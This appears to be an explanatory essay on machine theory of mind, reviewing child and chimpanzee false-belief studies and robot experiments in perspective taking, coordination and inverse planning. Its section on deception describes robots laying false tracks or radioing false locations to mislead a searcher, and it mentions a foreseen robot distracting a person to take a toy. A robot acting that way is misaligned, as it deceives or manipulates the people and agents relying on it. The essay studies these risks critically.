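# Theory of mind among robots, and the risks of machines that cooperate or deceive

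## What is theory of mind, and what would it be in a robot?

Theory of mind is the capacity to predict or explain another agent's behaviour by attributing goals, perceptions and beliefs to it. Psychologists first looked for it in chimpanzees and young children. Since about 2000, roboticists have tried to give machines something like it, at first to help robots deal with people and later with one another. A robot that can work out what a partner needs to know may also be able to work out what would mislead a rival, so the subject matters as much for safety as for engineering.

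An example with two robots and a wall shows what theory of mind involves. One robot, the actor, drives to the nearest target it can see. The other, the observer, watches and predicts where the actor will go. One target is close to the actor but behind the wall, visible only to the observer. Another is farther away, in the open. Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021), in *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, tested nearly this arrangement at Columbia University, with a real robot as the actor and an AI system watching through an overhead camera as the observer.

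The observer may have only watched many earlier runs. If the actor skipped walled-off targets every time, the observer can predict that it will do so again without any notion of sight. Such a behaviour model predicts what another agent will do without representing its goals or beliefs. It can be very accurate, but it is liable to fail when someone rearranges the floor in a way the earlier runs did not cover.

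Perspective taking means working out what another agent can perceive from where it is. Here the observer draws a line from the actor to the near target, finds that it crosses the wall, and concludes that the actor cannot see the target. The same method works for any position of the wall.

Now suppose the wall is gone and the actor has seen the near target. It turns away to recharge, and while it faces the other way somebody slides the target across the room. The observer sees the move. The actor's stored map still has the target in its old place, so the actor will drive there. To predict this, the observer has to keep separate records of where the target is and where the actor last saw it, and use the second, which it knows is out of date. A false belief is a belief of another agent that the observer knows to be wrong, and attributing one is the classic test of theory of mind. In a robot,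 the belief can be just an outdated entry in a map. The observer can't detect it from the room's layout alone, because the room looks the same after the move whether or not the actor was watching.

Ignorance is easy to confuse with false belief. The actor has no belief about the target while the wall hides it, but has a wrong one after the secret move. Chen and colleagues call their hidden-target trials a false-belief test, though by this standard they test perspective taking.

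### Chimpanzees, children and false beliefs

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who asked whether a chimpanzee "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and the system can be used to make predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to get bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars, or lay beyond a box that blocked his reach. The trainer froze the last five seconds, handed her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man first had to take heavy cement blocks off the box.

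Premack and Woodruff ruled out the simplest explanation for Sarah's choices, that she matched objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, by putting every object into every scene. They could not rule out association, because Sarah had reached and climbed for things all her life and might have picked whatever completed a familiar sequence. So they moved on to problems without food, such as a man locked in a cage or shivering beside a broken heater. These tests did not settle the question. Call (2001) still found the answer elusive, because chimpanzees know much more about seeing than a list of learned cues would suggest, yet this knowledge does not necessarily amount to understanding what others have in mind. In the example of the two robots, an animal may handle the wall and still fail on the moved target.

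Sarah's test did not involve false beliefs, so it could not show whether she was considering the agent's mind. An observer can predict what an agent with a true belief will do from the state of the world alone. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a correct prediction when the belief is false shows that the observer understands that the agent's mental state, not the state of the world, causes the action.

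Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into a task for children in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the watching child where Maxi will look. The abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives the results for two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the original place in both stories, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Bad memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered wrongly.

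The original experiment dealt with deception. Later in the stories, the protagonist wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead an opponent. Children who had passed the first part correctly answered 85% of the time that he would send the friend to the old place and the opponent to the new one, where the object really was. These children understood that a deceiver works from his own beliefs and may accidentally reveal the truth if those beliefs are false.

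The version most people know came two years later, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the task for a study of autism. Sally puts a marble in one container and leaves, Anne moves it to another, and Sally returns. Children also answer control questions about where the marble is now and where it was at first, which guard against lucky guesses, as Mao, Liu and colleagues explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023). But the task requires more than theory of mind. Bloom and German point out that a child must follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both places, so a failure may come from difficulty with any of these. The order in which children progress does seem informative, though. According to the psychologist Rakoczy, young children first understand that people see different things and want different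 things, and only from about age four that people can have false beliefs.

### Reasoning about minds, or borrowing one's own

How people do this has long been disputed. On one account, known as theory-theory, people reason from a body of everyday knowledge about minds. An observer robot of this sort would derive its forecast from general rules, such as that an agent goes after what it wants, cannot see through a wall, and looks for a thing where it last saw it. On the simulation account, the observer doesn't need these rules. It takes on the actor's goal and view of the room, runs its own decision process on them without moving, and forecasts that the actor will do whatever that process selects. Chen and colleagues add a modular account, on which the brain has structures specifically for this task, and note that many explanations combine the three.

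Premack and Woodruff had already considered something close to simulation, which they called empathy. They suggested that Sarah might put herself in the man's place and choose what she would do there. They also proposed a test. If the animal expects the same thing of every actor, empathy is enough to explain its choices, but if it expects different things of different actors, it must know something about each of them. A defender of empathy can reply that the animal imagines being that particular individual. But to imagine being a three-year-old child, Premack and Woodruff observed, one must already know what three-year-olds know, and at that point the two accounts are hard to tell apart.

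Simulation theorists can also explain wrong predictions by saying that people feed the wrong inputs into a sound simulation. Perner and Deborrah Howes designed an experiment to rule out that explanation. Its main character puts chocolates on one shelf, does not see a third person move them, and so wrongly thinks he knows where they are. Perner counts the outcome as evidence against simulation.

For a robot, the choice is partly practical. Rules about other agents must come from a programmer or a large amount of training data. Simulation takes less extra work, since the robot already has a planner, but it assumes that the other agent is built like the robot. For example, a robot that judges camouflage by what its own colour camera would detect will predict that green paint hides it among leaves. Wagner and Arkin (2016) point out in *Acting Deceptively* that a searcher relying on infrared would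 not be fooled. Simulation also requires a model to run, which is one reason some roboticists care about self-models, a robot's internal models of its own body and of what its actions will do. Chen and colleagues consider all three accounts too high-level and too centred on humans to apply directly to robots.

### From the nursery to the laboratory

Brian Scassellati, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought these ideas into robotics in work published between 2000 and 2002. According to Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, roboticists generally regard his 2002 paper as the first systematic attempt to apply models of child development to robots. His doctoral thesis, *Foundations for a Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (Scassellati, 2001), gives the fullest account. He worked mainly with Cog, a humanoid with a head, a torso and arms. He borrowed from Leslie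 and Baron-Cohen the idea that theory of mind is a set of separate skills, which children acquire in a regular order and which an engineer might therefore build one at a time.

The robot Cog had the early theory-of-mind skills. It classed moving things as animate if their paths broke a few rules of naive physics, and as inanimate otherwise. It found faces, estimated which way a head was pointing, and turned to look at the same thing. It also attributed simple wants to animate things. If an animate thing and a possible target had headings that differed by less than 20 degrees on average, and the distance between them did not grow, Cog recorded an approach. In one demonstration, Cog looked at a toy block after a woman looked at it, then reached for the block when she did.

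None of this involved belief. Scassellati wrote that no existing system could pass the Sally–Anne task on real-world input, and added in a footnote that passing is trivial for a program that is given the scene as ready-made abstractions and the rules for reasoning about them. This caveat applies to every later result too, because a robot's score on such a task depends on how much of the work its designers did beforehand. To get to belief, Scassellati proposed starting from shared attention, with the rule "if he sees what I see, then he knows what I know." Scassellati also foresaw that such a robot, if it wanted a toy in a locked box, might wait for a person to open the box, distract the person and grab the toy.

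Jung recounts that by 2018 the journal *Science Robotics* had listed theory of mind for robots among the field's grand challenges, but thinks the field has relied on the idea too heavily. In Jung's view, people mostly respond to one another, see how the response is received, and adjust, rather than decode each other's hidden states. A raised hand, for example, becomes a greeting when somebody treats it as one. Jung cites work on self-driving cars that negotiate traffic by modelling the dynamics of the interaction, and language models that produce sensible replies by predicting what plausibly comes next. The objection is good for handovers and lane changes, where each side continually reacts to the other, but weaker when an observer must predict where another agent will go while that agent is looking the other way.

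### Deception, lying and concealment

An example from Wagner and Arkin illustrates all three words. A robot has to hide in one of three corridors, and the searcher looking for it could equally be a robot. The searcher is the mark, the agent that a deceiver tries to mislead.

If the robot hides in the left corridor and switches off its radio beacon, this is concealment, because it withholds information without sending a false signal. If it first drives muddy wheels up to the centre corridor and then hides on the left, the tracks are deception, a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. If it radios "I am in the centre corridor" while its own records show it is on the left, it is lying, which means asserting what one takes to be false in order to be believed. Wagner (2016) ties lying to the capacity to make statements in a language, so the muddy tracks are not a lie.

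Concealment alone leaves its target ignorant, while deception leaves the target with a false belief. Some philosophers count hiding the truth as deception too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the case for separating them, which is that hiding the truth creates no false belief. An online essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, suggests measuring the difference by how a signal changes the logarithm of the probability that the receiver gives to the truth. Suppose the searcher begins with a probability of 1/3 for each corridor, and the left one is correct. Silence leaves the left corridor at 1/3. Tracks might raise the centre to 0.8 and lower the left to 0.1, which reduces the natural logarithm for the left corridor from about −1.1 to −2.3. The essay proposes calling a signal deceptive when it causes such a drop and the sender gains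 by it.

The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the liar to address someone they take to be a person, so nobody can lie to a robot, and one robot could hardly lie to another. Among machines it makes sense to drop that condition and keep the rest. The speaker must still believe the statement is false, whether or not it is. Maxi would be lying if he sent his rival to the drawer where the chocolate now is while believing it was somewhere else.

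Definitions of deception differ on whether it must be intentional. Wagner and Arkin use a 1988 definition by the psychologists Bond and Robinson because it also covers unintended cases, such as a grasshopper whose colouring passes for moss and rock. The traditional philosophical definition requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief, knowing or believing it to be false. A robot's control program might emerge from thousands of rounds of trial and error, in which programs that lit a lamp away from the food did better because rivals followed the lamp. Such a program would not represent rivals or their beliefs, so the robot would have no intention to deceive them. Its use of the lamp would be deception under Bond and Robinson's definition but not under the traditional one.

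An act can also be deception under the traditional definition but not under Bond and Robinson's. If a robot plans a false trail purely to protect another robot, and the searcher falls for it, the traditional definition counts this as deception. Bond and Robinson's does not, because the robot that laid the trail gains nothing. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, find the standard definitions in biology and philosophy inadequate and instead define a deceptive state as one whose function is to misinform.

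The definition of deception without intent is easier to apply to machines, because an outsider can check what a robot signals and whether it benefits without deciding whether its program intends anything. But this definition doesn't distinguish a robot that has worked out what its target will believe from one that repeats whatever has worked before. Only the first robot can devise a new trick for a new target. It may also have to consider nested beliefs, which are beliefs about what another agent believes, including what that agent believes about one's own beliefs. For example, the searcher may suspect that the tracks were left to mislead it. Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four such steps, after which people grow uncomfortable.

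The argument for treating theory of mind in robots as a public matter rests on three linked claims: robots that model one another will cooperate better; the same models will let them compete, in games and then in contests with real stakes, and conceal and deceive in order to win; and machines that can do these things call for policy. Chen and colleagues make the first two claims when they describe theory of mind as essential to cooperation, competition and deception. But each claim could be wrong independently of the others. Robots may coordinate well enough by modelling only behaviour, as Jung's traffic example suggests. The robot with the lamp deceives without modelling anybody, so deception could arrive long before theory of mind does, and rules introduced only once robots have theory of mind would come too late to address it.

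## Can a robot learn to predict another robot by watching it?

In the Columbia experiment behind the example of the two robots, the observer received a picture from an overhead camera and had to produce a second picture showing how the scene would end. Chen and colleagues did not give it the actor's motor commands, the coordinates of anything in the room, or labels showing which pixels were robot, target or wall. Most earlier researchers had supplied objects and actions as symbols, and the Columbia team wanted to know whether a machine could predict another's behaviour without them.

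The actor ran in a playpen of roughly three feet by two, according to Columbia's announcement of the results, *Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* (Evarts, 2021). Green circles served as its food, and in some scenes a red cardboard box stood in the playpen. The researchers programmed four behaviours. In the first, the actor drove straight to a green circle. In the second, it went by way of a point off to one side, and in the third, it zigzagged through two points on opposite sides of the direct line. In the fourth, it drove straight to the circle if it could see it and stayed where it was if the box hid the circle.

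The actor's control software determined whether the robot could "see" a circle by drawing a line from the centre of the robot to the centre of the circle and checking whether the line crossed the box. Evarts describes the robot as seeing circles in its camera, but Chen and colleagues state that it needed no sensor.

The researchers fit a whole run into one picture by combining the frames of a video and keeping the darkest value each pixel took, so a dark robot leaves a dark smear along its route. The observer's input showed the first half of the route as a smear for the first three behaviours, and only the opening scene for the fourth. The correct output was a picture of the complete route, without the food if the actor had reached it. Both pictures were 64 by 64 pixels.

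The observer was a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical values, in this case about 570,000 weights. Its first layers condense the input picture into coarse features, and its later layers use these to build a new picture at several levels of detail. During training, the software calculates the squared difference between each pixel of the network's picture and the same pixel of the real outcome, then averages these squares over the whole picture. It adjusts the weights to reduce this average, which has no term for food, walls or goals.

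This way of scoring explains why the observer's predictions are sometimes blurred. If the actor might go either left or right, the picture with the lowest expected error is a blend of the two. When the researchers supplied only the opening scene, which didn't show which of the four behaviours would follow, the observer produced either one of the possible routes or a blur. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage of working in pictures, since a blur can represent uncertainty without any added mechanism.

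The team recorded 2,400 pairs of pictures, split evenly among the four behaviours, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. They then rotated and mirrored the pairs to get ten times as many. Doing this after the split kept copies of test scenes out of the training data. The test had 1,200 pairs for each behaviour, made from only about 120 recorded runs. The observer succeeded in 98.5% of cases on average.

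Image-processing software scored each prediction as a success if the predicted route came within one robot diameter of the centre of the food. This mainly checks whether the observer picked the right destination, since a predicted route could miss the elbow entirely and still pass. The researchers excluded the 6.65% of cases in which the software could not find the route or the food in the picture of the real outcome, mostly because the run was so short that the robot covered the food. If all of these cases were counted as failures, the observer's success rate would still be about 92%. The exclusions also depended on the real outcome and not on the prediction, so they probably did not hide many failures.

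But the 98.5% figure is weak evidence of perspective taking. Three of the four behaviours did not depend on the box, and their input already contained half the route. Evarts links the figure to the actor's "visibility handicap", which applied only to the fourth behaviour.

### What the actor could see

A second experiment dealt directly with what the actor could see. The actor now always drove straight to the nearest green circle in its view, and each scene held two circles and a box. In visible scenes the actor had a clear view of the nearest circle, but in hidden scenes the box blocked that view, so the actor drove to the farther one. The training set was smaller, with 600 pairs that the researchers expanded to 6,000.

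They first trained the observer on visible scenes alone. It was right on 97.3% of new visible scenes but only 56.8% of hidden ones. After they trained it on an even mixture of the two, its score rose to 100% on hidden scenes and 98.2% on visible ones.

A network that had firmly learned to pick the nearest circle would have been wrong in almost every hidden scene. The score of 56.8% is closer to what guessing between two circles would produce, which suggests that the network had no settled response to a box standing on the direct line, a layout missing from its training. The observer could tell whether its partner could see the circle only after the researchers had filled half of its training set with hidden scenes, and the paper concludes that this teaching was necessary. Chen nevertheless told Evarts that the observer could understand this "without being guided", and called the ability "perhaps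 a primitive form of empathy".

The researchers then moved the box in hidden scenes from in front of the nearer circle to in front of the farther one. The observer switched its prediction to the nearer circle. This is better evidence than a score on random scenes because only the box's position changed, so it must have caused the switch. However, the paper gives only two examples and no success rate for this test.

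In a simulated copy of the playpen, the team also changed how things looked. The observer stayed accurate when the robot, the box or the food changed size. It did worse when the colours of the food and box shifted 40% of the way towards each other, and it failed at 60%. Any observer that identifies food by its colour, including a person, would fail at that point, because past the halfway mark the food is closer to the box's original colour than to its own. The failure therefore doesn't show that the network had learned only about red and green. A blue box would have been a fairer test. It blocks the view as well as a red one, so the observer should cope with it if it had learned about obstacles rather than red patches.

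Chen and colleagues call this second experiment a false-belief test on the grounds that the actor's real policy differs from the one the observer has learned from visible scenes alone. By that reasoning, the observer has the false belief. The actor, unlike Maxi or Sally, has no false belief. Its program uses only the present layout, so it can't look for food where the food used to be.

### Reading behaviour or reading minds

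A sceptic can explain all of these results without mentioning sight. The network may have learned that the smear leads to the nearest green patch that a straight line can reach without touching red. An observer that relies on this rule about walls and paths has only a behaviour model.

The design makes this hard to rule out. The actor drove in straight lines, so its line of sight to a circle was also its path there, and the box blocked both at once. The two explanations could be separated by adding a glass wall, which would stop the robot without hiding the circle, or a curtain, which would hide the circle without stopping the robot, but the experiment had neither. A deeper difficulty is that the actor's program contained the rule about lines and boxes, so a network that had learned the rule would have learned everything there was to know about this actor.

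People who study animal minds have argued over the same problem since Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* explains how a "behaviour reader" could pass such tests without attributing mental states. A behaviour reader could judge whether somebody can see an item by following the rule that agents approach things when their eyes are open and their bodies face the right way.

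Some experiments make such rules less plausible. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes work by Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee watches somebody hide food. The chimpanzee is more likely to go for the food later if a dominant rival did not see it being hidden. Premack and Woodruff had asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Based on such evidence, Call and Tomasello answered "a definite yes" in a broad sense of the term, but probably no if it requires understanding false beliefs. A sceptic could still explain this behaviour with a rule, such as avoiding any food that a dominant animal was facing when it disappeared.

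The study of dogs avoided such rules by giving the dogs experience of new kinds of barrier, then testing whether they would use it to work out what somebody else could see past the same barriers. The dogs could not rely on behaviour they had already observed, because the barriers were new, and they failed the test. An equivalent test for robots would need an observer with a body. It would drive behind a sheet of smoked plastic, find out whether its own camera could see through, and then predict the behaviour of an actor it had never watched near such a sheet. The Columbia observer was a fixed camera connected to a network, so it had no experience of its own to use.

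Chen and colleagues suggest that the observer represented the actor's mental state "at least implicitly". They anticipate the sceptic's objection and reply that no theory-of-mind experiment, with humans or robots, can prove whether an observer fully models the actor or only appears to. *A commentary on theory of mind* also doubts that more experiments will settle the matter for animals or young children.

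The reply is right about proof, but its reasoning could be used to excuse any test, however weak. Evidence can favour one explanation without proving it, and researchers can get evidence from a neural network that they could never get from a child, because they choose every picture it learns from. Training the network on visible scenes alone was such an experiment, and the result counted against the idea that it would work out the actor's view unaided. The general worry also remains. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites a warning by Aru and colleagues that neural networks may solve theory-of-mind tasks by "shortcuts", which work on the test and fail elsewhere.

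### From the ceiling to the robot's own camera

Chen and colleagues list the experiment's main limits. Their observer had a full view from above, while a robot at work usually has only its own camera. They studied one simple actor, which did not model the observer in return. Two robots that model each other would face an endless regress of predictions about predictions.

Within months, Lipson's group replaced the overhead view with one from a camera on the robot itself. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) put two small wheeled robots, a hider and a seeker, on a board 1.2 metres square with three obstacles. The hider had to predict what the seeker would see, based on its own camera's view. Software turned the camera's depth readings into a map of the floor that showed which parts were in view. A network used this map and a possible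 route for the hider to predict the map the seeker would have at a chosen moment, up to about 25 seconds ahead. A second network judged from the predicted map whether the seeker would have caught the hider.

The second network judged correctly in 88.5% of 1,000 new simulated cases. Accuracy was 76.6% when the first network predicted only the hider's own future view, so modelling the other robot's view added about twelve percentage points. On the physical robots, the full system reached 88.4%. Each prediction starts from a possible route, so the hider can also compare how the seeker would respond to different moves, which the Columbia observer on the ceiling could not do.

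Unlike the earlier actor, the seeker was programmed to drive to where it had last seen the hider when it lost sight of it. It was then acting on an outdated record, as Sally does, and a good forecast had to account for that. This setup is closer to a false-belief test than the experiment called one. But the reported scores don't separate these moments from the rest, so we can't tell how well the network handled them.

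The hider still had some help that a robot in the field would lack. An overhead camera tracked both robots, although the hider received the seeker's position only when the hider could see it. During training, the hider was also given the seeker's actual view as the correct answer, which a real opponent would be unlikely to provide. The seeker followed the same fixed program throughout.

Five years later, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, used an overhead view only to measure results. They ran up to 40 small robots that pushed boxes into a hole in the middle of an arena. Each robot had a forward-facing camera and a cheap on-board computer, and the robots exchanged no messages. To produce training data, a person drove one robot with a joystick, and a network learned to imitate the person's commands from the robot's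 camera images. The nine other robots in the arena were parked in one set of data and pushing boxes in another.

Surprisingly, training among moving robots prepared robots less well for working among them than training among parked ones. In tests with ten robots, those trained among parked robots delivered boxes faster, while those trained among moving robots often failed to avoid their neighbours and caused traffic jams. Tripling the data helped the second group only a little. The researchers suspect that data from a busy arena is too noisy, because so much happens at once that the person's reactions become less consistent.

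Some of the networks also learned to predict the next two camera frames in compressed form, less than half a second ahead. This improved performance when the training data included moving robots but reduced it when the other robots had been parked, presumably because there was no movement to learn from. Even with prediction, the robots trained among moving ones performed worse than the best of those trained among parked ones. Each score is an average of only three runs, but the ranking was the same when the person could see only what the robot's camera saw.

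This finding fits Jung's doubt that watching alone is enough to understand a social situation, though noisy data would explain the result equally well.

### Actors that remember, and actors that look back

Work on more complicated actors has mostly been done in simulation. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, a method that writes programs to fit an agent's observed behaviour and uses them to predict what the agent will do next. It predicts the actions of both machines and people, and deliberately leaves out their beliefs and goals. The Columbia actor would suit the method well because it was following a short program. The tests used text descriptions and at most 19 kinds of action, so they do not show whether the method can handle the continuous movements of a physical robot.

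*Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) uses an actor that can be wrong about where objects are. The actor searches simulated rooms for objects such as keys, and remembers where it saw each one until it finds the object gone. When it leaves a room, the light goes out, and objects may change places in the dark. The observer sees only the lit room, so it has to remember what the actor saw earlier. The Columbia test lacked this element. But the observer doesn't see the swap either, so it can't always know that the actor's belief is false.

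It is unclear whether an ordinary neural network can distinguish what another agent believes from what is true. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) says that a well-known network by Rabinowitz and colleagues handles false beliefs "to a certain extent". The paper also cites evidence from Nematzadeh and colleagues that standard networks do not distinguish appearance from reality, and suggests that designers may have to build in some assumptions about how agents act.

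The hardest limitation to remove has been that robots do not model one another. In *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with teams of two to four robots chasing faster opponents. They trained a network to predict the whole team's moves from what one member could see. Building a controller on the internal features the network had developed while learning to predict improved performance, but just giving a controller its teammates' predicted moves did not. When the researchers erased the teammates' positions from the input, success in one setting fell from 78.7% to 66%, while a team whose controller had never learned to predict teammates did no worse than before. The trained robots were evidently using information about one another. However, their partial views were artificial, since the researchers constructed them from an overhead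 camera and a motion-capture system.

He, Schwager and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Theory of Mind*, gave each of two robot arms its own network and had them pour coffee beans together without exchanging messages. During training, each arm's network had to reconstruct the other arm's internal representation from its own summary of the shared scene. The arms poured cleanly and returned to rest in 13 of 15 trials, compared with 7 of 15 for a simpler pair of separate networks. This is weak evidence that either arm was modelling the other. The part of the network that did the reconstructing also received the other arm's representation as an input, so that part did not need to infer the representation. The two systems also differed in several other ways, and both arms relied on a fixed camera that showed the whole scene.

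A more recent system, *MAWAM* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the regress by using one model for the whole team. The model takes in every robot's camera views and generates all the robots' next movements and future camera views together, so no robot has to guess what another expects of it. Two robots with three cameras each, and no overhead camera, succeeded in 67.8% of trials at filling a laundry bag, folding a towel and handing over an umbrella. When the researchers cut the connections between the two robots' parts of the model, the success rate fell to 52.2%.

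They also tested whether one robot adjusts to another's delay. In a simulated relay, four arms passed a shoe down a line, and the researchers froze one arm for 16 time steps just after it had let go. The next arm started a median of 12 steps later than usual. Without the connections, it started only 6 steps later.

The system is also relevant to the Columbia team's idea of predicting in pictures. Learning to predict future camera views during team training made some tasks much easier. In one, where one arm must hold a lid open while another puts food inside, the robots succeeded 78% of the time with this training and 47% without it. Once trained, they did about as well when the model left its predicted pictures unfinished, so learning to predict what others will see can apparently help even if the robot never completes the picture.

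All this depends on robots pooling their camera feeds and sharing a controller, as teammates can. A rival will not share these, so a robot has to predict it from its outward behaviour alone, as the observer on the ceiling did, and usually with a much worse view.

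## How can a robot work out what another robot wants and believes?

A robot can infer a rival's goals and beliefs from its movements, even if the rival doesn't share its camera feeds or plans. Researchers call this inverse planning. The observer starts with a model of how an agent with certain goals and beliefs would act, then works backwards from the rival's moves to the goals and beliefs that would explain them. The method assumes that the rival usually picks an efficient way to get what it wants, given what it believes. If it moved at random, the observer could learn nothing about its goals from its moves.

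A robot can use Bayes' rule to work backward from another robot's move to the wants and beliefs behind it. The observer lists the possible explanations and gives each a starting probability. It multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed move if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In the earlier example of the two robots and the wall, suppose the observer can't tell from its angle whether the wall hides the nearer target from the actor, so it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Its model of the actor gives a move towards the farther target a probability of 0.9 if the nearer one is hidden, and 0.1 if it is in view. The actor moves towards the farther target. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for hidden and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for in view, so the probability that the wall hides the nearer target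 is now 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. A second independent move in the same direction raises it to 0.81 / 0.82, or about 98.8%.

The second move is independent only if the actor makes a new choice, for example after someone carries it back to its starting point. A robot that has set off towards a target will probably keep going, whatever its reason was. An observer that treated every video frame as new evidence would become almost certain within a second, from a single decision.

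The observer also has to consider what the actor wants. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the actor prefers the farther target and heads for it with probability 0.9 even when it can see the nearer one. The probability that the wall hides the nearer target is then only about 78% after one move and 82.7% after two. Further moves cannot raise it above 83.3%, because a hidden target and a preference for the other one lead to the same behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, the observer needs to see the actor in a different situation, such as with the wall gone.

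### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues built an observer that infers an agent's beliefs and desires together, and compared its conclusions with people's (*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, 2017). They modelled the agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard description of an agent that must act without seeing everything relevant to its decision. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and their effects, what the agent can observe, and the reward for each outcome. The agent's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible state, which it updates after every observation.

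For each candidate explanation, the observer starts with the prior probability of the agent's initial belief, its desires and the layout. It multiplies this by three probabilities: that the agent would see certain things from where it stands, that it would revise its belief in a certain way as a result, and that it would then choose the action observed. The model allows the agent to choose a worse option by mistake, but at the setting that best fitted people's judgements, the agent was about twelve times as likely to choose an option as an alternative worth one unit less.

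In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck in the other parking space, and goes back to the Korean one. Neither space held a Mexican truck, but the sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was probably in the other space. The model produced the same result, since this combination best explains why he made the detour and then turned back.

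Baker and colleagues tested the model on 73 such scenarios, leaving out five others in which no sensible agent would have behaved as the student did. In a second experiment, participants could not see three food carts and had to work out the carts' locations from an agent's search path. The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the model and a rival that used only movement cues, such as whether the agent walked towards a spot. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

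| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the true layout | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Predictions based on movement cues matched people's judgements of belief as well as the full model did, which supports the sceptics who explain such abilities without mental states. But the researchers had to fit the cues separately to each experiment, and even with 48 adjustable weights the cues did much worse on the carts.

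The scores measure agreement with people, who can be wrong about an agent. A robot needs to predict correctly what the agent will do, which this study did not test. The cart experiment still shows how an observer can use another agent as a sensor. A robot that sees another robot look around a corner and turn back learns something about what is there.

Observers can also infer beliefs forward, from what an agent has had a chance to see. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a robot do this for a human teammate in a household. The robot tracked the state of the home and estimated which parts of it the person could have observed. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, and used the estimated beliefs to decide when the person needed help. Forward inference works before the other agent has acted, but it can't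 be used to infer what that agent wants.

Robots that cross paths react to each other, so one robot's moves can't be understood without considering the other's. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) treats the observed behaviour as the solution to a game and searches for the goals that would produce it. Most earlier methods picked the goals that made the observed behaviour most likely, without estimating how sure the robot should be of them. The Bayesian version estimates this uncertainty and uses visual cues as well as movement. It narrowed down other agents' intentions faster than earlier methods and made the interactions safer.

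### A network that learns to model agents

Inverse planning requires someone to write down how agents perceive, form beliefs and plan. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to learn this from examples instead. Their network, built mainly at the AI company DeepMind, has three parts. The character network condenses recordings of an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers that describes that agent. The mental-state network does the same for the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode. The prediction network combines both with the current scene to predict the agent's next step, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

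The network trained on many agents, so it learned both how agents generally behave and how to adjust quickly to a new one. For simple agents that moved at random, its estimates came close to the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

Other agents had goals, and each preferred one of four coloured objects on an 11-by-11 grid that also contained walls. Most agents lost 0.01 points with every step, but a fifth of them lost 0.5, so those agents usually took whatever was closest. If an agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that it would go for the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network's prediction was less certain and mostly favoured a nearby object again. Like the observer in the example with the wall, the network had to tell preference from circumstance, and it did so after seeing a single path.

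The network also separated agents that had sight but no memory into two groups, a distinction its designers had not known about. When the researchers compared its predictions for each group, they found that one explored by following walls on the left and the other by following walls on the right.

For the false-belief test, agents could see only a window of 5 by 5 squares around themselves and had to step on a starred square before taking their preferred object. When an agent reached the star, there was a one in ten chance that the objects would swap places. The researchers steered agents past their preferred object to a star at varying distances from it. If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, it saw the change and became much less likely to turn back. If the swap happened farther away, the agent still headed for the object's old location.

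The network received the whole grid as input, including every swap, and had to predict what an agent that had missed a swap would do. It got the pattern right, although it predicted that swaps just outside the agent's view would have some effect. This was a real false-belief test because the agents' memories could be out of date.

The network did about as well when its training included no swaps, whereas the Columbia observer performed close to chance until its training included hidden scenes. This comparison makes the network look better than it is, because agents with a small field of view often ignore distant objects, so its training included many examples of this behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the result to the agents' behaviour rather than to any special feature of the network's design.

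The network may have learned only a rule about distance, that changes more than two squares away do not affect an agent's next step. In a further test that partly addresses this objection, the researchers trained the network on agents with windows of different sizes, so it had to infer from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see. One fixed distance would not have been enough for this, but the network could still have relied on a separate distance for each kind of agent.

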